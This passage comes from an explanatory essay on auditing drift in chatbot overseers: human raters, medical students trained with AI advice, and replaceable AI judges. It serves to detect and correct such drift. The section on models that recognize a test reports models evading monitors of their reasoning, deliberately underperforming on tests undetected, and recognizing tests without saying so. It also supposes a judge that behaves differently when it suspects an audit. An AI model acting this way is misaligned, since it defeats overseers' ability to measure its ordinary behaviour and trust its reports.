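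A lower threshold can also be the right response to new information. To keep total harm as low as possible, a judge should flag a case when the chance of a violation exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed violation)

If a missed violation does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the judge should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being a violation. Suppose the nurse learns in June that answers like those she approved have injured patients. She then has a good reason to flag more of them. A quota set by her manager would not be a good reason, but it could lead her to the same verdicts.

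### The hidden-criterion study

The same difficulty arose in a real experiment. Cabitza and Vicente (2026) had 289 medical students make simulated diagnoses, some of which depended on a hidden criterion. During training, one group received only an AI system's advice, a second also saw how confident the system was, and a third learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. The students then judged 70 cases alone.

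| Accuracy without AI | Advice only | Advice and confidence | Advice and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cases with the hidden criterion | 48.0% | 46.2% | 55.8% |
| 40 cases with known criteria | 78.3% | 80.1% | 74.2% |
| All 70 cases | 65.3% | 65.5% | 66.3% |

Cabitza and Vicente interpret the feedback group's higher accuracy on the hidden-criterion cases as a transfer of knowledge. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalyzed the data and also found this group ahead of the advice-only group, by 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 15.1). But they noticed that the right answer to every hidden-criterion case was "positive", so students who had become more inclined to say "positive" would have done better on those cases without discovering anything.

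The other cases give some support to this suspicion. Compared with the advice-only group, the average student in the feedback group got about 2.3 more hidden-criterion cases right and about 1.6 fewer of the rest. This is what a lower threshold could produce, though students who had discovered the criterion might also have applied it where it didn't belong. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues rightly leave both explanations open. A better test would include cases that resemble the hidden-criterion ones but lack the decisive feature, so that the right answer is "negative". (Cabitza and Vicente also assigned students to groups by birth month, so the comparison assumes that birth month has nothing to do with diagnostic skill.)

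### Traces of the AI system's influence

If an overseer makes the same mistakes as an AI system, the system is an obvious possible cause. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier experiments with images of dark and light cells, this time with 86 medical students. Half of the students first judged images with advice from a simulated AI system, which was again wrong only on images with 40% dark cells, while the other half worked alone. All the students then judged 25 more images without help.

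| Images judged without AI | Had used the AI | Had never used it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the kind the AI had misjudged | 26% | 1% |
| Errors on other images with a right answer | 0% | 2% |
| Evenly split images classified in the direction of the AI's error | 76% | 39% |

Students given the AI's advice thus made many more errors on one kind of image and slightly fewer on the others. There is little evidence for the reduction. Each group gave 645 answers to the other images that had a right answer, so a 2% error rate means only about a dozen mistakes. The published significance tests also treat these answers as independent, although each student gave 15 of them.

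Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a single change could explain the whole table. Suppose a sample is diseased if more than 50% of its cells are dark. The AI's advice fits a cut-off between 30% and 40%, say 35%. A student who had absorbed that cut-off would misjudge images with 40% dark cells and call evenly split images diseased. They would also find images with 60% dark cells easier, because these are 25 points from the cut-off instead of 10. Images with 30% dark cells should become harder, but the published averages combine them with easier images.

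If this explanation is right, the students imitated the AI's rule, which was right for some images and wrong for the rest. It therefore makes little sense to say that they learned from the AI on some images and were corrupted by it on others. A snapshot that contained none of the images the AI misjudged would have shown only a slight improvement.

Resemblance is convincing here because students who had never used the AI almost never made its errors. Resemblance can mislead without such a comparison, which a snapshot doesn't provide. Glickman and Sharot's AI system learned its bias from people's labels, so a person and an AI system can share an error that the person made first. The auditor also needs to know which of the AI's answers are errors. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, notes that a learner who disagrees with an AI system is not necessarily wrong. Similarly,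 an overseer who comes to agree with the AI on a supposed error may have found a mistake in the answer key.

Changes that grow with exposure are another possible sign of corruption. Students who reported relying more on the AI later made more of its errors on their own (a correlation of 0.63). But failing to spot the AI's errors may have led students to rely on it, and those who made more errors also rated it as more accurate.

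Learning can also grow with exposure, since people improve with practice and may pick up something useful from a good AI system. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had unintentionally guessed the model's criteria. Whether that was harmful depends on how good the criteria were.

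### Transfer to new cases

Testing overseers on new cases can distinguish those who have understood a principle from those who have memorized verdicts, so *Tool and Trainer?* tests whether novices who trained with AI get better at diagnosing new cases on their own. But people can transfer a bad rule as easily as a good one. The medical students had never seen evenly split images during the assisted phase, yet they classified 76% of them in the direction of the AI's error.

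Looking at which judgments a change affects is more informative. Trattner considers people who accept, reject or withhold judgment on claims after reading the evidence. Someone who learns that a trial in athletes may not apply to other people should get better at judging claims that depend on that point, whichever response is right, and should judge other claims as before. Someone who has only become more cautious will accept fewer claims of every kind. In Trattner's simulation, a moderate increase in caution lowered accuracy by 9.8 points on claims that people should accept, and raised it by 4.3 points both on claims they should reject and on claims they should withhold judgment on. Average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, so looking at the average alone would have hidden the change.

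Trattner's method assumes that a general tendency such as caution affects every topic equally, but an overseer's drift may affect only some topics. For example, a chatbot's confident answers about children's doses may have made the nurse lenient about those doses only. Her change would then be confined to one topic, as it would be if she had learned a rule, so the auditor would need an answer key to check whether her new approvals were correct.

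### Opposing arguments and outside readers

An auditor could also have someone argue against the overseer's new view. A nurse who approves an answer only because she has seen hundreds like it may reconsider when a colleague argues that it is dangerous. If she has instead studied the drug, she can explain why the colleague is mistaken.

However, a poorly founded view can survive strong evidence. DHInsights, a trade publication, describes a July 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health* in which medical professionals assessed a treatment for a fictitious disease. An AI system had wrongly classified groups of patients as highly or barely sensitive to the treatment, and the professionals tended to trust it even after seeing results that contradicted it. A skilled opponent can also argue people out of well-founded views, and some people are easily swayed, like the military cadets who changed their answers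 twice in one sitting.

The test is more useful if the auditor argues for wrong verdicts as well as right ones, on cases with known answers. Suppose the nurse changes her mind in 60% of cases when the argument is for the right verdict and 15% when it is for the wrong one. Then she responds to the quality of arguments, at least on such cases. If both figures are 60%, her changes of mind show only that she is easy to persuade.

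Alternatively, the auditor can show an overseer's reasons to outsiders who don't know about the AI system. If pharmacists who have never used the nurse's AI assistant find her December reasons better than her January ones, the assistant's fluent style and constant repetition can't have influenced them directly. But an AI system may have supplied the reasons, and bad reasons can be persuasive.

EndoAI (2026) reports a trial in which 111 medical students answered 25 exam questions with no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a misleading one. The misleading explanations were plausible and often used true premises to support a wrong conclusion. The students had not yet started their main clinical training, and those without explanations got only 21% of the questions right, so they were poorly equipped to notice the flaws. Experts would probably notice more of them, but mainly because they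 already know many of the answers. Their approval is therefore least informative on questions they can't answer themselves. It also doesn't show that the nurse's stated reasons changed her verdicts.

### The residual-state framework

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues offer a common way to describe such findings. They separate what a person achieves with an AI system from the "residual human state", which is what the person carries into later work. This includes skill, a tendency to rely on AI, and any biases acquired from it. They define the effect of using AI as a difference between two histories:

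residual effect = state after one history − state after another history, at the same later time

The other history can involve AI, such as the same system with feedback added. Each part of the state can show a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect, and claiming no effect requires an equivalence test.

To find the assistant's residual effect on the nurse, an auditor would need to know how she would have judged in December without the assistant, and her January verdicts don't show that. Corbett and Tangen's experiment, also reanalyzed in the framework paper, shows how much this can matter. It involved 375 people with strong misconceptions about psychology. Right after an AI system corrected their misconception in conversation, people believed it 36.6 points less on a 100-point scale than people who had talked to an AI about a neutral topic. Two months later, the gap was 20.8 points.

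The gap between the two groups narrowed by almost 16 points, but only about 6 of those points came from belief rebounding among the people the AI had corrected. The rest came from the neutral group, whose belief fell by almost 10 points without any correction. Part of that fall may be regression to the mean, since the researchers had selected each person's strongest misconception.

The remaining 20.8-point gap is also a lasting AI influence that most people would call learning, so persistence is not a sign of corruption. But the framework doesn't distinguish learning from corruption. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues call its pluses and minuses descriptive rather than normative, because an increase in skill and an increase in bias both count as pluses. We call this change learning because we know from other evidence that the misconceptions were false.

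### A changed state, scale or concept

Researchers who measure change with questionnaires faced a related problem in the 1970s. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager (1976) distinguished three kinds of change in people's ratings. Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, explain them with examples from management:

- In alpha change, the state itself has changed. Managers behave differently after a training course, and their staff rate them differently.
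- In beta change, the rater has recalibrated the scale, so that identical behavior gets a 2 the first time and a 3 the second.
- In gamma change, the rater has redefined the concept, for example by coming to understand "peer leadership" differently.

A repeated case doesn't change, so if the nurse gives it a new score, she may have started giving high scores for helpfulness more readily, or she may now count an admission of uncertainty as helpful. Or she may have noticed a wrong dose that she missed in January. The scheme doesn't fit this last possibility well. It would count as alpha change by elimination, because her scale and her concept are unchanged, but the change was in her skill.

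Each of the three kinds of change can be either learning or corruption. Bedeian and colleagues note, for example, that a company may train managers specifically to change how they understand a concept, so that they all mean the same thing by it.

Their own method is designed to remove recalibration. On both occasions, people rate how things are and how they would like them to be. The method assumes that people's ideals stay the same, so any consistent movement in the ideal ratings comes from the scale. For each person, the researcher fits the line

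later ideal rating = a + b × earlier ideal rating

If a is 0 and b is 1, the scale has not moved. If a is 1 and b is 1, every rating has moved up by a point, so the researcher converts an earlier 3 into a 4 before comparing it with later ratings. A weak correlation between the two sets of ideal ratings may mean that the concept has changed.

This correction would be risky for overseers because their ideals may themselves have drifted. Suppose months with a chatbot that rarely warns patients have lowered the nurse's idea of how much warning is ideal. The formula would treat her lower ideal ratings as a change of scale and correct for them, removing the drift the auditor wants to find.

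### Asking people to rate the past again

Health researchers often use retrospective re-rating instead. After treatment, patients rate their current health and then re-rate their earlier health by their current standard. The researchers interpret the difference between the two ratings of earlier health as recalibration. McPhail and Haines (2010), in *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, tried this with 101 older hospital patients and also asked them to recall their original answers.

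| Rating | Average, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Health at admission, rated at admission | 63.2 |
| Health at discharge, rated at discharge | 72.5 |
| Health at admission, rated again at discharge | 45.7 |
| Original admission rating, as patients recalled it | 47.5 |

The original ratings show an improvement of about 9 points, while the re-rating implies about 27. The patients' standards seem to have shifted by more than 17 points, but the patients also remembered their original answer as almost 16 points lower than it was. On a second measure of health, the two estimates of improvement differed by a clinically meaningful amount for 83.2% of patients, but for only 7.9% after McPhail and Haines corrected for the recall error.

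This drop looks like strong evidence that faulty memory, not a new standard, explained most of the difference. The arithmetic of the correction gives a reason for doubt:

corrected change = change in the original ratings + (recalled answer − new rating of the past)

Patients who can't remember how they felt or what they answered may give the same number for both questions. The bracket is then zero, and the corrected change equals the original change even if their standards have changed. The close match may therefore only mean that patients couldn't tell the two questions apart.

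Interviews give further reason for caution. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, had 24 cancer patients think aloud while rating their health before radiotherapy, and again afterwards while rating their current health and re-rating their earlier health. In 102 of 162 re-ratings, patients had a different period in mind than the first time, described their earlier condition differently, or both. They were supposed to use the same standard for the current rating and the re-rating, which they gave in the same interview. Yet they changed what they compared themselves with more often between those two ratings (83 times) than between the original and current ratings (70 times), which were about six weeks apart. A 2026 study of knee surgery, *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment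 Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, acknowledges that no valid method yet separates recalibration from faulty recall.

A snapshot audit avoids part of this problem because the nurse can reread the January answer and her January verdict instead of relying on memory. But the two verdicts together still don't show which standard is better. McPhail and Haines observe that choosing between their measures also means choosing between the patient's perspective at the time of each rating and the patient's perspective now.

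### Questions with no answer key

*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* notes that when patients rate their own health, there is no external standard of known accuracy, so each person is their own standard. Some of an overseer's verdicts have no external standard either. In January the nurse thought that a chatbot should urge a patient to see a doctor even if the patient couldn't afford a visit, and in December she thinks it shouldn't. An auditor can't calculate her discrimination, because there is no agreed list of answers that deserve approval.

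On one view, evidence about how the nurse came to change her verdicts can still settle whether she learned. A court can throw out a bribed juror's verdict without first deciding whether the defendant was guilty. An auditor can likewise ask whether the nurse encountered new facts, heard both sides and had time to think. If her verdicts changed only for patients who can't pay, that fits a reason about cost better than general leniency. The auditor could also split a group of overseers, so that half hear the case for the recommendation first and half hear the case against it first. If the two halves end up with different views, the order of the arguments influenced them, and nobody regards that order as a reason for either view.

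The opposing view is that every such test presupposes a standard. Suppose the nurse changed her mind after reading fifty messages from patients who felt humiliated by advice they couldn't afford to follow. One auditor says she learned what the advice does to people, while another says fifty emotional appeals wore down her concern for safety. They agree about what she read, when she read it and how her verdicts changed afterward, so more evidence about the process won't end their disagreement. Testing whether her verdicts changed only for patients who can't pay has the same weakness, because it assumes that cost is relevant.

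Defenders of process evidence can reply that people agree more about bad causes than about right answers. Both auditors would reject a change that came from exhaustion or threats. If it turned out that a chatbot had invented the fifty messages, both would conclude that the nurse had been misled, whatever they thought of her new view. But this reply fails if the messages are real, because whether she learned something then depends on whether the patients' humiliation is a good reason to drop the recommendation, and the auditors already disagreed about that.

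## What is different when the overseer is itself an AI model?

If a company has kept an old AI overseer and its instructions, an auditor can run the overseer on both old and new cases and compare its judgments with its successor's.

AI overseers, which researchers usually call judges, are cheap to audit. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) puts the price of one verdict from a strong judge on a short text at about $0.0016. Repeating the 4,900 cases needed to detect a 2-point shift at a 25% flip rate would then cost about $8, compared with $7,350 for human raters who spend three minutes on each case and earn $30 an hour. A judge also doesn't normally remember cases between runs, so the auditor can repeat them without waiting.

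### Two judges and two sets of cases

Suppose a company replaces its AI judge during the year. In December, the auditor has the old and new judges each decide whether to approve the same 2,000 chatbot answers, 1,000 from January and 1,000 from December.

| | January answers approved | December answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| January judge | 70% | 72% |
| December judge | 75% | 88% |

The company's ordinary reports would show approval rising from 70% to 88%. By the January judge's standard, however, the chatbot has improved by only 2 points. The December judge approves 5 points more of the January answers than the January judge does, and this is the drift that an ordinary snapshot audit would find. On the December answers, the gap between the judges is 16 points, which an audit limited to old cases would miss. The December judge is therefore especially lenient toward the new answers, by

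(88 − 72) − (75 − 70) = 11 points

If the two judges disagree on about 20% of the cases in each set, the margin of error on this figure is about 4 points.

The company may have trained the chatbot on the December judge's verdicts and so taught it to produce what this judge rewards. Or the new answers may be better in ways that the January judge can't recognize. The January judge may also lack information about a dose that regulators approved in June, and so reject correct answers. Giving both judges the same up-to-date drug reference would reduce this last problem. Experts could distinguish the other two explanations by checking a sample of the December answers on which the judges disagree.

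The January judge may not be a neutral standard either. If the company used its verdicts to train the chatbot, the chatbot may have learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so 72% may be too high.

Rerunning the January judge on the January answers is useful even though the auditor already has its original verdicts. If the judge now approves 64% instead of 70%, something in the setup has probably changed, and the comparison with the December judge is unreliable.

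### Why a rerun may not match

Even an unchanged judge can contradict itself, because AI models usually choose their words partly at random. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 4.5 and 4.6, as judges on a benchmark called Arena-Hard. When each version judged the same items again, one changed 5.16% of its verdicts and the other changed 14.71%. When the two versions ranked ten AI systems, they disagreed on the order of about 5 of the 45 pairs. So a company that switches judges may get one that is less consistent, as well as stricter or more lenient.

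Running the judge several times on each case reduces random differences between its verdicts. If a judge departs from its usual yes-or-no verdict 8% of the time, two single runs will differ on about 15% of cases, while two majority verdicts from five runs each will differ on less than 1%. In practice the gain will be smaller, because the inconsistency is probably concentrated in borderline cases. If a judge approves a case in half of its runs, more runs won't produce a stable verdict. For these cases the auditor can record the share of runs that end in approval. A rise from 50% to 80% would be drift, even though a single pair of runs might show no change.

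The judge's prompt, which contains its instructions and scoring rules, can change as well. The effect of such a change is much easier to test in AI judges than in people, who may only half remember an old rule. A judge given only the old prompt does not have the new one in its context. The auditor can therefore run each model with each prompt and see how much of a shift in judgments comes from the model and how much from the prompt.

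A company that rents its judge from a provider may not have a copy of it. Zhang and Esposito note that a provider can change a model while still serving it under the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, says that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI first launched. It also says that scores in earlier reports are generally not comparable with the new ones, because OpenAI's policies, graders and test data change.

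Providers also withdraw models. A company would still have the January judge's old verdicts, but could no longer use that model to judge December's answers. A company that expects a withdrawal can have the old judge and its successor both judge one last batch of answers. Or it can avoid the problem by using a model whose files it can download and keep.

Old cases can also enter the new judge's training data. According to Kong and colleagues, Netflix adds the explanations that people rate each week to the examples it uses to tune its judge. If the auditor later used those explanations as repeated cases, the judge might match the old verdicts because it had learned them. OpenAI faced a similar problem when it tested whether users could trick GPT-6 Astra into giving dangerous help. It took half of the test prompts from an attacking model whose prompts it had not used in training. An auditor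 can likewise withhold half of a snapshot from everyone who trains judges. If the December judge matches the January verdicts on 95% of the available cases but only 85% of the withheld ones, it has probably learned some of the old verdicts.

### A new judge version as a new rater

Zhang and Esposito's study of an interviewing agent used human reviewers. They propose also treating each version of an AI judge as a separate rater, but did not test this. Their results show how badly a change of rater can distort an average. An interview's batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer identity together explained 16.2%.

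They recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and having at least one rater work on every batch. A company can do this with AI judges by running the old judge on a share of each month's cases after the new one takes over. A stored judge may also be a steadier reference than a person. The gap between the two main human reviewers varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across nine batches, more than chance would explain.

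However, Zhang and Esposito's adjustment gives each rater a fixed severity on each aspect of the interview, and two versions of a judge can differ in more complicated ways. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which draws on 14,882 calls to AI judges, concludes that a new judge can move all scores up or down, become stricter on one criterion and more lenient on another, or lose the ability to distinguish levels of quality. Newer judges were not consistently stricter or more lenient than older ones.

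The paper therefore recommends trying a new judge on stored cases before relying on it. If all scores have moved by a similar amount, the company can convert them. If the judges rank the cases differently, conversion can't work, and the company has to rescore the old cases. For example, if the old judge gave three answers 5, 6 and 8 and the new one gives them 5, 8 and 6, adding or subtracting points won't restore the old order. If the new judge can no longer tell good answers from mediocre ones, the company shouldn't use its scores.

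Zhang and Esposito warn that when human reviewers all drift in the same way, the drift looks like a change in the agent. The same could happen with two AI judges if one provider updated both, so the auditor still needs to give the judges old cases again.

Li developed a way to do this continuously. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of cases, which Li calls anchors. The current judge then scores one of them at regular intervals among the new cases. A change in the gap between its scores and the human labels must come from the judge, since nothing the chatbot does can alter the anchors. (If a fact behind a label changes, though, a judge that knows the new fact will seem to have drifted.)

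Checking for drift after every new score would normally produce many false alarms. In Li's experiments, a standard test on a rolling window of recent scores raised a false alarm in 75% of runs without any drift. Li's method instead works like a series of bets that the gap has moved. It starts with a stake of 1. If the judge has not changed, the stake shouldn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks. For a judge that scores several criteria, each of which could become stricter or more lenient, the method raises an alarm when a stake reaches

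2 × number of criteria / 0.05

With three criteria, the limit is 120.

A separate test checks for a drop in the quality of the chatbot's new answers. If the anchors trigger an alarm before this test does, or soon enough afterward, the method attributes the change to the judge. When Li replaced Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 240 on another.

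When the chatbot and the judge change at about the same time, the method reports a change only in the judge, because a changed judge makes the alarm for the chatbot unreliable. The company would have to restore or recalibrate the judge before it could find out whether the chatbot had become worse.

### Models that recognize a test

A judge might recognize an audit even if it doesn't remember the cases, for example because the answers look dated or arrive in an unusual format. Recent models are getting better at noticing tests. According to Mowshowitz's summary, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), of the safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

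OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra distinguishes metagaming from oversight gaming. In metagaming, a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. In oversight gaming, it also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is supposed to measure. A judge that approved answers carelessly in ordinary work but checked them thoroughly whenever it suspected an audit would be oversight gaming. In adversarial trials that pushed it to evade the monitors, GPT-6 Astra was able to do poorly on tests on purpose without detection. These findings concern models whose own behavior was under test, so they don't show how often judges recognize audits or change their verdicts as a result.

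The effect on an audit could be large. Suppose the January judge approves 80% of a set of answers, and the December judge would approve 90% of them in ordinary work but returns to 80% when it suspects an audit. The auditor would miss the 10-point drift entirely if the December judge always recognized the audit, and would measure a 5-point drift if it recognized the audit half of the time. The two-by-two comparison would have the same flaw if the auditor ran all of it on special audit software.

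The best way to keep the judge from behaving differently in an audit is to send repeated cases through the live system, with the same prompt, tools and format as new work. To test for a difference, the auditor can send a random half of the cases through the live system and the other half through the audit software. If the judge approves 90% of one half and 80% of the other, the audit software isn't measuring the judge's ordinary standard.

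An auditor can sometimes tell from the judge's written reasoning that it recognized a test, but a judge that doesn't mention a test may still have recognized it. OpenAI warns that models may stop writing such thoughts down as training continues, and Mowshowitz says GPT-6 Astra already recognizes tests without saying so. He also thinks it safe to assume that future Astra models will always recognize tests unless OpenAI changes course. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but an auditor loses little by planning for this.

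### When people correct the judge

Companies usually keep an AI judge in line by comparing it with people. In Netflix's weekly sample of explanations for its recommendations, at least three people rate each one, and the majority decides the correct label, according to Kong and colleagues. The company then calculates how well the judge and each person match these labels. The judge passes if

judge's score ≥ average human score − 2 × standard deviation of the human scores

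If the judge falls below this limit on any measure, Netflix retunes its instructions. The judge never fell below the limit during a five-week test with tens of millions of viewers, so Netflix has not yet retuned it in live operation.

Allowing the judge to score up to two standard deviations below the human average is sensible, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority and the judge's doesn't. If three people and a judge are each independently right 80% of the time, each person will match the majority in 84% of cases and the judge in only 74%. But the allowance also grows when the raters' scores are further apart. Human scores of 95%, 90% and 85% put the limit at 80%, while scores of 98%, 90% and 82% lower it to 74%. The check on the judge would therefore become weaker when the raters had become less reliable.

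Drift that the raters share causes a different problem. Suppose that in January the raters and the judge reject the same 400 of 1,000 explanations. Over the year, the raters stop objecting to exaggerated comparisons between shows, and by December they would reject only 300 of the same 1,000. The judge still rejects 400, so it passes only 600 of the 700 explanations that the raters now accept, or 86%. If the limit is 90%, this triggers an alert. The company retunes the judge until it rejects the same 300 as the raters, which restores perfect agreement. The weekly check flagged the judge even though only the raters' standard had changed, and retuning copied their drift into the judge.

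Rerunning the January judge would expose the change, because it would still reject 400. But it would also repeat any faults it had in January. If it and the January raters had mistaken lively comparisons for exaggerated ones, the later raters may have corrected that error, and retuning would have passed the correction on to the judge. The rejection counts would be the same whether the later raters had corrected an error or introduced one.

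A company can therefore use the stored judge to find disputed cases without assuming that its judgments are correct. In this example, the company would examine the 100 explanations that the January judge rejects and the December judge accepts. People who have not worked with either judge could check whether the comparisons are accurate, without knowing which judge accepted the explanations.
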